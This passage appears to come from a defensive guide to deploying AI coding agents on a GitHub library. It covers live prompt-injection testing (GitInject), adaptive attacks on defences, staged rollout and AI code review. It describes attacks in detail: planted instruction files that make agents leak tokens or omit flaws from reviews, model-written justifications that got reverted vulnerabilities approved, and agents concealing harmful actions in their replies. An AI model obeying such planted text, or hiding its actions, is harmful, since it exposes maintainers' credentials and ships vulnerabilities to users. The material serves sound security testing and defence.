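| Any of the three in Agentic Workflows | Accounts with write access | A separate job carries out stored requests | The actions that the maintainers declared |

Copilot limits where the agent can write, but it doesn't hold the write for inspection in the same way. This is how the attack that Guan reported could use a commit to send out stolen credentials. The limits protect the default branch, but a secret is exposed once it is on any public branch.

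Claude Code Action needs more care from the maintainers. An attacker who took over the agent could use the broad default permissions that RyotaK described without waiting for another job. With Codex, the workflow's author chooses the token's permissions.

Maintainers can build the separation themselves around either action. The agent's job, with its read-only token, saves the patch as an artifact. A second job, which runs no model, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository, refuses changes to workflow files and pushes one new branch. The second job is a short program, but maintainers have to write and maintain checks that GitHub's system already includes. A mistake in this job is serious because it holds the write token.

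For the library, Agentic Workflows is probably the easier choice for all three agents. The triage agent would declare labels as its only output, the review agent one comment, and the fixing agent one pull request. Only the fixing agent would have access to a package site. If an outsider took over the fixing agent under these settings, the most likely result would be a malicious patch on a new branch with a convincing description.

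## Testing the deployment before granting write access

If the setup works as designed, an outsider who takes over one of the library's agents can now do little harm. Before turning the agents on, the maintainers should verify this by testing the model, its tools, the workflow and the permissions together. Testing the model alone isn't enough. With the same model, Cursor carried out the Ghostcommit instructions and Claude Code refused them. The route from Cline's triage agent to its release credentials ran through a build cache, which no test of the model would have examined.

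### Running attacks in disposable repositories

Isbarov and colleagues built an open source framework for this kind of test, also called GitInject. It attacks real GitHub workflows in repositories that exist only for the test. Each run has six steps:

1. The framework creates a public repository and adds the workflow, some source files and any secrets the workflow needs.
2. It puts the attack text in the chosen place, such as a pull request description.
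3. It opens the issue or pull request, which starts the workflow.
4. It waits for the job to finish and collects the logs.
5. It checks what happened, for example whether a token appeared in a comment.
6. It deletes the repository.

For most attacks, step 5 uses only GitHub's own records. Text that fooled the agent might also fool a model acting as judge, but not a search for a leaked token. Some attacks, such as those that make a reviewer overlook a vulnerability, leave nothing to search for. The researchers used a model to judge these attacks and read every verdict they reported.

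Researchers tested eleven named attacks on five workflows that run agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applies to every workflow, so they tried 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded against at least one model. Each vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity. They ran each combination five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same outcome.

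The researchers used the vendors' published example workflows, changing only the trigger in Google's to `pull_request_target` so that the job would have its secrets on pull requests from forks. The pull request results for Gemini therefore apply to projects that use the same trigger.

### The same instruction in two places

Isbarov and colleagues also tested whether an attack's location matters. For each of two attacks, they placed the same instruction once in the pull request description and once in an instruction file on the unmerged branch. One attack was meant to steal a credential, and the other to get a flawed change past the reviewer.

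| Models | Attacks that worked from the description | Attacks that worked from the instruction file | Pairs in which only the file worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Neither | Both | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | Approval of the flawed change | Both | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Both | Both | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | Neither | Neither | Not counted |

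In ten of fourteen pairs, the attack succeeded through the instruction file but failed through the description. This total leaves out the two models on which every attack failed, which makes sense for isolating the effect of location, but including them would make it ten of eighteen. The effect is clearest in the theft of Google's model key. Across the three Gemini models, all 15 attempts through the description failed and all 15 through GEMINI.md succeeded.

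In the approval test, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a CLAUDE.md file containing instructions not to comment on that kind of code. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but reported it when the researchers submitted the same module without the file. The library's maintainers should run the same control, because otherwise they can't tell whether a reviewer followed the instructions or failed to find the flaw.

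The result held across different wordings. Ten paraphrases of each attack, tried once each on one Claude model, all succeeded from the instruction file and all failed from the description. The result varied somewhat by platform, so a clean result on one platform is weak evidence about another. Both Claude attacks worked from the instruction file on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code. On Hugging Face, however, the theft also worked from the description in all five runs, and the approval attack did so in one of five.

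Newer models may resist these attacks better, but not reliably. The newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both attacks, while Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the instructions in both files. All three vendors have since released newer models, so the maintainers need to run the comparison on the model they plan to use.

The maintainers can check that the library's review agent loads instruction files only from the default branch by opening a pull request from a fork. The pull request adds each instruction file the agent might load, with a harmless line telling the agent to begin its review with a particular word. If the word appears, the agent has followed an instruction from the fork. If it doesn't, the agent may still have loaded the file and ignored the line, so the maintainers should also check the agent's log to see which files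 it loaded.

### What simulated tests miss

Many published results come from simulated tests, in which a program stands in for the agent's tools and returns prepared answers. These tests are quick and cheap. To find out how well they predict real attacks, Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulated tests with live runs on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack succeeded live in 14 of the 69 combinations.

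AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the FIDES figures, missed ten of those fourteen, or 71%. The other two benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all fourteen. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight of the 55 attacks that failed live.

The simulators missed attacks because the simulated shell has no local Git settings file. On a real runner, the step that copies the repository can leave the job's token in that file, where an agent may find it. In the simulated shell, an agent that obeys the attacker gets an empty answer, so the simulator records a failed attack. The false alarms arose because the simulators don't enforce the real runner's restrictions on the network and on environment variables.

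These percentages depend on the choice of attacks, since six of the ten tasks in the comparison rely on something that exists only on a live runner, which the three benchmarks were not designed to imitate. The comparison still shows that passing a simulated test is not enough to clear a workflow for use. It also shows that overall accuracy is a poor guide. InjecAgent and ToolEmu detected none of the attacks that succeeded live, yet they agreed with the live result more often than AgentDojo did (80% against 74%), because most of the attacks failed live and always predicting failure therefore scores well.

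A live test can also mislead if it starts from the wrong account. In one attack, a failing test's error message led a repair agent to move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs when the researchers used the repository owner's account. From an outside account's fork, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks. The library's maintainers should run their attacks from an account with no permissions. They should also record what stopped each attack, because the next edit to the workflow could remove a condition that blocks outsiders only by accident.

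### What each safeguard leaves open

Isbarov and colleagues then tested several safeguards against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave each configuration five legitimate review tasks, such as spotting a vulnerability or noticing missing tests.

| Safeguard | Honest tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
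| Don't leave the token in the Git settings | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | All four attacks on the reviewer's judgement, theft of the Gemini key, running up the bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | All four attacks on judgement, running up the bill |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Token theft and false approval through the description, running up the bill |
| Accept only trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |
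| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything except an automatic merge |
| First three safeguards together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | False approval through the description, running up the bill |
| First three plus trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |

No safeguard stopped every attack while still letting the agent complete every honest task. Only the first has no drawback. It is a single line (`persist-credentials: false`) that prevents the step that copies the repository from saving the token. The library should add it to every job that doesn't need the saved token, whether or not the job runs an agent. The line protects only that copy of the token, so it did not protect the Gemini key, which the attack took from another process's memory.

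Restricting the tools removed the shell commands the thefts relied on, but it also made the legitimate task that needed a shell impossible. It can't protect the reviewer's judgement, because a reviewer can leave out a finding without a shell.

Removing Markdown files keeps the attacker's instruction file away from the agent, but also removes legitimate documentation. It may also miss instructions in other formats. Gemini CLI, for instance, can load custom commands from TOML files, which the researchers didn't test. Loading instruction files only from the default branch, as the library plans to do, targets the same attacks and leaves the rest of the documentation in place, but nobody has measured that option in this comparison.

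The trusted-authors rule stopped all nine attacks, but all nine came from outside accounts, which the rule always refuses. It would not stop a malicious file that somebody had already merged. It would also refuse pull requests from honest outsiders, which the library wants its agent to review.

Limiting the agent to advice scored worst, with nine successful attacks, but the scoring didn't measure its main benefit. An attack counted as successful if it reached its original goal, such as leaking a token or producing a misleading review. This safeguard acts after that point, by preventing a misleading review from leading to a merge without human involvement. The library needs this limit as well as other protection against leaks.

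An attacker can run up the owner's model bill by opening a pull request with a description of the maximum length that gets the agent to produce a very long answer. One such pull request cost the owner $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. The researchers projected a cost of $32 to $111 for a hundred pull requests. A spending limit on the key caps the loss, but the agent stops working for everyone once the attacker reaches the limit. The library could also reject very long descriptions before starting the model.

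With only five honest tasks, a drop from five to four is a single failure, so the table can't show small differences in usefulness. None of the configurations put the write action in a separate job. The library's design might do better than any of them, but the maintainers have to test it to know.

### How many clean runs are enough

Even if an attack on the triage agent fails all five times the maintainers run it, its true success rate could still be high. The Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating a proportion from a small sample, gives an upper limit on that rate.

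Let p be the true success rate, n the number of runs and p̂ the share that succeeded. The ends of the interval are the values of p that satisfy:

(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/n

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With no successes, p̂ is zero, and the upper end simplifies to:

p = z²/(n + z²)

If an attack fails in all five test runs, the 95% Wilson upper limit on its success rate is 3.84/(5 + 3.84), or about 43%. An attack that works two times in five could still fail five times in a row. Isbarov and colleagues give the same limit for their clean results and warn against reading them as rates close to zero.

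Turning the formula around gives the number of clean runs for a chosen limit:

n = z²(1 − p)/p

The maintainers would need 35 clean runs for a limit of 10%, 73 for 5% and 381 for 1%. (A common shortcut, 3/n, gives slightly lower limits because it sets only an upper bound. It is why 43 failed attacks in the replay by Nakibly and Babo left a possible rate of about 7% and not 8%.)

GitInject typically takes one to two minutes per live attempt, so 381 attempts in sequence would take between six and thirteen hours. Its offline mode rebuilds the agent's prompt and sends it straight to the model in under five seconds. That mode is useful for finding promising attacks, but only live runs should count towards the limit, since the offline mode leaves out the runner.

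Even 381 clean runs cover only the attacks that the maintainers tried. If they repeat one text 381 times, they learn almost nothing about whether a better text would succeed. If they use a mixture of texts, the limit applies to the mixture's average success rate, but a real attacker can use whichever text works best. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that nothing changes between the test and the attack.

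Even a low attack success rate per attempt may be too high, because an outsider can keep trying by filing more issues. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which passes one half at 69 attempts.

Rules that ordinary software enforces are easier to test. The library's write job should refuse the label "approved" every time, whatever the model requests. The maintainers can temporarily replace the model with a short script that requests every forbidden action, and confirm that the write job rejects each one. This takes a handful of runs rather than hundreds, and it shows what happens when the model has already failed, which is more useful to know.

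### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks also can't adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. A model or a person repeatedly proposed texts, saw how the defended system responded, and revised the most promising attempts. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

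A newer test of web-browsing agents showed the same gap. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that the original attacks succeeded on at most 4% of 1,024 tasks for each of seven models. When the attacker could revise each attack, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate was between 31% and 95%.

| Source | Defence | Model | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Marking untrusted text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
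| Nasr and colleagues | Marking untrusted text | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% |
| Nasr and colleagues | PIGuard, a detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | None stated | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | None stated | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% |

The last two rows show why it is risky to choose a model by its score on fixed attacks. GPT-5.5 had the best score of the seven models, yet adapted attacks succeeded against it twice as often as against Claude Sonnet 5. In the older study, fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but adapted ones succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases.

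When the automated search succeeded, the median number of queries was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. On 29 scenarios that both the search and human participants attempted, the search broke 69%, while the participants, in a competition with more than 500 entrants, together broke all of them. The best single person who tried all 29 broke 75%.

These results may overstate the danger to the library. The agents were tested on office tasks such as sending email, and the automated attacker sometimes saw a detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally wouldn't. But the library's workflow files are public, so an outsider can copy them into a private repository and rehearse the attack there as often as the budget allows. The outsider can then file a single polished issue, and the maintainers would see none of the failed attempts.

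Nasr and colleagues did not test designs that fix the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, such as CaMeL, because the designs themselves would have blocked most of their attacks. Their results therefore weaken the case for marking and detection but not the case for structural limits.

The largest body of evidence that includes coding agents comes from a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents, some of them reviewing pull requests in copies of real projects.

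The participants made 8,648 successful attacks, including some against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding scenarios had the lowest rate of the three kinds of scenario, at 2.5%. The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

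That description is reasonable for an average attempt, but not for a determined attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in its results. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace as participants made more attempts. The share of scenarios in which someone eventually succeeded is more relevant for the library.

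The competition also has lessons for building a test set:

- Attacks that beat a weak model say little about a strong one. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas those that had beaten Opus worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time.
- The same attack on the same model didn't always work twice, so one failed run doesn't eliminate it.
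- The agent's own summary is poor evidence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply also passed the checks for concealment about half the time.

An agent that completes the user's task is not necessarily safe. *SecPO* (2026) describes a model trained against adaptive attacks. In one set of 140 successful attacks on this model, it also completed the user's task in 75. The training had cut the attack success rate by roughly a factor of ten and raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which many attackers could still pay.

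The organisers have kept running the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also advises that tests of agent hijacking should be adaptive. A small project can't hold a competition, but it can give an attacking model a fixed number of queries for each goal. A limit of 200 is sensible, because Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Someone who knows the library should then spend a few hours attacking the agents by hand.

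Some of these attacks will probably mislead the model. The maintainers should record whether each attack did so separately from whether it had any forbidden effect on the repository. A misled triage agent is tolerable if it can only pick the wrong label from the three it is allowed to set. The design has failed if the agent's text reaches a shell or sets any other label.

### Introducing write access in stages

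The maintainers can now introduce the agents in stages, beginning in a test repository with the same workflows and settings as the production repository. Each production secret should be replaced with a fake one that has a unique value, so that it is easy to search for in comments, commits, logs and saved files. The model key has to be real, so it should have a low spending limit.

Every attack in the test set needs a benign counterpart. For the triage agent, the maintainers can run old issues with known labels, each with and without an added attack. They should include legitimate issues that look like attacks, such as a crash report that quotes an error message worded like a command, because an agent that refuses anything suspicious would pass every attack test but fail to label these issues.

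The table lists the stages for the triage agent. The numbers are judgement calls that a project can adjust to its size and the harm a mistake would do.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Test repository | Everything planned, with fake secrets | The write job refuses every forbidden request; 73 live attack runs have no forbidden effect; the agent labels at least 18 of 20 honest issues correctly |
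| Observe only | Read real issues and record the label it would choose | It agrees with the maintainers on at least 90 of 100 consecutive issues and requests nothing but the three labels |
| Propose only | Request a label, which the write job adds after a maintainer approves it | Maintainers accept at least 45 of 50 genuine requests and reject all five wrong ones that a colleague has planted |
| Limited writes | Have the write job add one of three labels without approval, up to a daily limit | No further step, since the agent has no need for other write actions |

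If an attack has a forbidden effect in the test repository, the maintainers should find the cause, fix it and restart the count of 73. Repeating the runs without a fix until one series is clean would make the 5% limit meaningless.

Observing the agent on real issues measures its usefulness but doesn't test its security. At the census average, centuries would pass before the library was attacked, so a month without incident doesn't show that the agent is secure, and the planted attacks have to continue in the test repository. The measure of usefulness is also approximate, since agreement on 90 of 100 issues is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 83% to 94%. This stage also carries some risk, because outsiders can read workflow logs on a public repository and an agent could print a secret there.

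The planted requests at the third stage test whether maintainers check what they approve. People who approve fifty correct labels in a row may stop reading them, and missing a planted request shows that they are approving out of habit. In that case, the project should not count their approval as a safeguard for the other agents either.

The review agent can go through the same stages with different tasks. At each stage, the maintainers should give it both clean pull requests and ones with known flaws to find out whether it misses problems or invents them. Its final permission is to post one comment.

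The fixing agent should come last and needs a stricter test, because a subtle vulnerability in a patch is harder to notice than a wrong label. A limit of 1% would take 381 clean runs, which may be too expensive for a small library. The maintainers could accept a weaker limit if they also keep the agent at the propose-only stage for longer, reading each patch before the write job pushes it. At the last stage, the agent may push a new branch and open a pull request. None of the three agents should be allowed to approve, merge, tag or release, whatever the test results.

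Each test result applies only to the setup that produced it, so the maintainers should retest after changing the model, the agent program, its tools, its instructions, the workflow or the repository's permissions. Even rewording a request may shift the result a little, as it did when Zhu and colleagues attacked Codex.

After a change, the agent should return to the propose-only stage until it passes the tests again. If the model or a tool is new, the maintainers should run the full set of attacks, including a fresh adaptive search, because old attacks may fail on the new setup while others succeed. For a small edit to the workflow, the scripted requests and a sample of the attacks may be enough. Fixing the versions of the model and the action prevents unannounced changes to them, but the platform can still change, as GitHub's build cache did before the attack on Cline. The library's maintainers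 should therefore also repeat the tests on a schedule, perhaps monthly, even when they have changed nothing.

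## Reviewing an agent's change before it is merged

Once the fixing agent has passed its deployment tests, it can open pull requests on the library's real repository, and the maintainers have to decide whether to merge each one. The tests check that the agent stays within its permissions, but a pull request that stays within them may still contain a vulnerability or a mistake.

### The checks in order

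Automatic checks should run before anyone reads the patch, because they take little effort and reviewers have limited time. The check for changes to protected files has to come first, since a patch that edits the tests or a scanner's settings could make the later checks pass.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Protected files | The patch doesn't touch workflows, instruction files, dependency lists or the other checks | Anything about the rest of the patch |
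| Tests the agent did not write | The behaviour that maintainers thought to test still works | Whether the patch adds behaviour that no test covers |
| Static analysis | The code has none of the patterns the tool looks for | Whether the code does what the maintainers want |
| Secret scanning | The patch contains no credential in a known format | Whether it contains a disguised one |
| AI review | A model reported no serious problem | Whether there is one |
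| Human review | A person accepted this commit | How closely that person read it |

The library's write job already refuses changes to workflow files. For other sensitive files, the maintainers can use GitHub's CODEOWNERS file, which assigns files to named people, and require an owner's approval before a merge. It should cover every instruction file the agents load, the build scripts, the test settings and the CODEOWNERS file itself. It should also cover the dependency lists, because one new line there can bring in thousands of lines of code that reviewers won't see in the diff.

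Tests that the agent wrote are weak evidence that its change is correct, because an agent that misunderstood the request will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding. The workflow should run the test files from the default branch against the patched code, and run the agent's new tests separately. A new test for a bug should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code, because a test that passes on both doesn't detect the bug.

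Static analysis means examining code without running it, for example to trace whether a user's text can reach a shell command. The description of a change cannot affect a conventional analyser's results, but many analysers skip a line if a comment in the code marks it to be ignored. The library should therefore treat any new comment of that kind as a change to a protected file.

The write job has to scan for secrets before it pushes, because a published credential stays exposed even if the pull request is later rejected. Scanning is only a backup to keeping secrets out of the agent's job.

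The last two checks depend on judgement, and researchers have studied both.

### What happened to agents' pull requests in 2025

Most studies of how people review agents' work use AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues assembled. Only a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests includes the comments, reviews and code changes these studies need. The subset covers 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Its data stop in mid-2025, so it covers agents that vendors have since replaced.

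*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares acceptance rates for pull requests, excluding those still open. Maintainers accepted 85.8% of pull requests from Codex, 74.6% from Cursor, 71.3% from Claude Code, 55.5% from Devin and 55.0% from Copilot, compared with 82.6% from people.

Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, found that 90.6% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review comment, and for Codex the figure was 98.2%. These figures do not rank the agents by code quality. Developers start Codex directly, so many may simply have merged work they had just requested. One repository also supplied 8,913 of the pull requests, more than a quarter of the subset.

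Acceptance also depended heavily on the type of task. Rahman and colleagues report that it ranged from 61% to 92% for documentation and from 42% to 82% for bug fixes, depending on the agent. They count open pull requests as not accepted, which lowers their figures. The library's fixing agent works on bug fixes, the harder of these two tasks.

Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people, to find out why maintainers had rejected them. In 67.9%, nobody had given a clear reason. Among the agents' pull requests, the most common stated reason was that the project had chosen another solution (9.2%), followed by inactivity (7.5%). Most of the inactive ones came from Devin, which can close its own pull requests after a week without activity. A bug or a broken interface was the main stated reason for only 1.1%.

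Eight of the agents' pull requests failed because they were too large, and no human pull request failed for that reason. Eight is a small number, but size also matters for security-related changes.

### Security-related changes

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched the subset for words such as "vulnerability" and "password", then checked the 2,598 matches by hand. They confirmed 1,293 security-related pull requests, or 3.85% of the subset. Maintainers accepted 61.5% of the closed ones, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for security-related pull requests and about seven minutes for the rest.

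The researchers conclude that people examine agents' security work more strictly. Their own breakdown by author makes this less certain:

| Author | Accepted, security-related | Accepted, other | Median time to close, security-related | Median time to close, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.1 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
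| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.3 hours | 12.9 hours |
| People | 79.2% | 83.5% | 7.0 hours | 4.4 hours |

Codex wrote about two thirds of all the pull requests but only about a fifth of the security-related ones. Its pull requests had the highest acceptance rate and closed fastest. The combined figures would therefore show a gap between security-related and other pull requests even if maintainers treated each agent's security work the same as its other work. There is also a large gap within Claude Code's pull requests, but it is based on fewer than 70 security-related ones.

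The size of a pull request also explains part of the gap. Siddiq and colleagues divided the pull requests into three groups by description length, a rough measure of size. In the short and medium groups, maintainers accepted about 86% of security-related changes and 84% of the others. They accepted security-related changes less often only in the long group (53% against 60%), where the median time to close was 16.5 hours against 5.7. The paper's estimate that the security penalty is 3.7 times as large for agents as for people is based on the combined figures, so it is probably exaggerated.

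Long pull requests on security matters are slow to review and often fail. Vulnerability fixes had the lowest acceptance rate of the four kinds of security work, at 54%. The library can therefore ask its fixing agent for one small patch per bug. None of these studies measured whether the changes maintainers accepted were secure.

### How the description affects an AI reviewer

A review agent receives a pull request with a title, a description and commit messages, usually written by whoever wrote the code. GitInject showed that instructions in such text can manipulate the agent's verdict. A false account of the change may also do so, even if it contains no instructions.

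Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, first tested this on single files. They gave six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Each model judged every file under five prompts, for a total of 14,910 queries. The prompt wording ranged from a firm claim that the vulnerability was present to a firm claim that it was absent.

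| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged, told there is no vulnerability | Fixed files flagged, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% |

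The first column can mislead without the last, because a model that flags 97% of vulnerable files and 97% of fixed ones has not distinguished between them. Some flags on fixed files pointed to other real bugs, but when the researchers checked a sample by hand, 75% of the flags were false alarms.

The researchers also checked whether each flag on a vulnerable file named the actual vulnerability. With the neutral prompt, 54% of Opus's flags and 42% of Sonnet's did. Multiplying these rates by the share of vulnerable files flagged suggests that Opus found about 52% of the vulnerabilities and Sonnet about 41%. After the false reassurance, the same calculation gives 55% and 44%, so for these two models the reassurance seems to have removed mostly flags that named the wrong vulnerability. The reassurance affected GPT-4o mini far more, and the model then correctly identified only eight of the 247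 vulnerabilities.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) offers some support for this reading in its survey of related work. It cites an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues in which information about the author or an earlier analysis swayed all eight models tested, mainly by changing how willing they were to flag code rather than how well they told good code from bad. It also cites a test by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models, but with only 100 samples, that test could easily have missed a modest effect.

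A determined attacker does much better than one who only adds a reassuring sentence. In their second experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues took 33 old vulnerabilities from 20 projects that use Claude Code or CodeRabbit, another AI review tool. They undid each fix in an isolated copy and submitted the result for review. With a plain description, the tools rejected 29 of the 33, and a bug in CodeRabbit caused three of the four approvals. Adding stock phrases that claimed authority or correctness made almost no difference, and some raised suspicion.

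The researchers then had a model write a tailored justification for each change and revise it after every rejection, for up to ten rounds. The tools approved 32 of the 33 changes, and each round cost less than $2. When the researchers resubmitted the approved versions, Claude Code approved them again in 76% of reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%. The one change that failed used a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit objected to it every time, whatever the description claimed, and a conventional analyser could have made the same objection.

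Removing the text was an effective defence only when done thoroughly. With the description removed, the tools rejected 16 of the 32 changes. With the commit message and code comments also removed, they rejected another 12. The tools had approved the remaining four even with a plain description. According to *Trusting the Tool*, separating code from its comments worked better in another experiment than telling the model to distrust the comments.

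The library can apply this with little effort. Its review agent should first judge the diff without seeing the description, commit messages or comments. To explain the purpose of the change, the workflow can give the review agent the sentence the maintainer wrote when assigning the fixing agent. An outsider's pull request has no such sentence, so the review agent may wrongly object to some honest changes whose purpose isn't clear from the code. A false objection is less harmful than a false approval, and a maintainer can correct it.

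### How many defects AI reviewers catch

Figures from companies that use AI reviewers tend to look better than those from the experiments. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites a system at ByteDance with 75% precision and one at Ericsson where developers rated 96% of 206 findings correct. Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are right. A reviewer that made one correct comment and missed nine defects would have perfect precision, so the library can't use these figures to estimate how much its review agent will miss.

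In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) measured misses more directly. They reversed the fixes for 150 publicly known vulnerabilities and presented each resulting code change, unaltered, with 15 different false descriptions. These called it, for example, a refactoring, an urgent repair or a change that colleagues had already approved. The reviewing agent could search the repository, and its instructions didn't mention security.

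Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, reviewed all 2,250 combinations, and at least one of them approved 1,062, or 47%. False claims of earlier approval, fake bug fixes and invented expert reviews got past them most often. They usually caught changes disguised as refactoring.

Melo and colleagues then gave those 1,062 pull requests to eight agents. For SQL injection and code injection, the two strongest, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, cited the actual security problem as the reason for rejection more than 80% of the time. For use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, the rates were 30% and 20%. Ordinary attacks would probably be easier to catch, because the researchers had dropped every pull request that both small models rejected. Even so, an agent that reliably spots one kind of vulnerability may miss most cases of another.

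An AI reviewer is useful for finding problems, but a lack of comments from it is weak evidence that a patch is safe. Developers seem to treat its comments with some caution. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% said they check whether AI comments on pull requests they review are valid. That figure is self-reported, and these checks don't cover problems the AI missed.

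### Human reviewers under load

Human reviewers know things that the diff doesn't show. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests opened between December 2024 and September 2026. At least 6.5% named existing code outside the change, such as a function that the agent could have used. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method misses many references. Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so this knowledge is useful whether a person or an agent wrote the patch.

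Reviewers may not have enough time to review an agent's changes carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal ten months later. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

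The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The kind of review changed as well:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
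| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Nearly all of the fall in human review was in reviews with comments. The typical reviewer still wrote about three such reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

This is the closest the evidence comes to showing approval fatigue, in which people approve requests out of habit because there are too many to examine, but it isn't proof. A reviewer may approve without comment because an AI reviewer has already raised every point, or because the patch is fine. AI-authored pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same developers and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers approving them out of habit.

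He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted, and no sign of extra bug fixes after AI-authored changes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers don't revert or fix a vulnerability they haven't noticed. The company also employs its developers, whereas the library takes patches and bug reports from strangers.

Open source data show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories belonging to AI developers or devoted to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell for all kinds of pull request.

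He et al. advise planning review capacity as carefully as the capacity to write code. For the library, the simplest way to do this is to limit the fixing agent to two open pull requests at a time and have it wait when both are awaiting review.

### The xz backdoor

An attacker can also create the overload on purpose. In 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to XZ Utils, a compression library that most Linux systems include. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran the project unpaid. In 2022 several accounts with almost no other history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to share the work. Collin replied that his time was limited and mentioned his mental health. He gradually gave Jia Tan a larger role, and eventually the right to publish releases.

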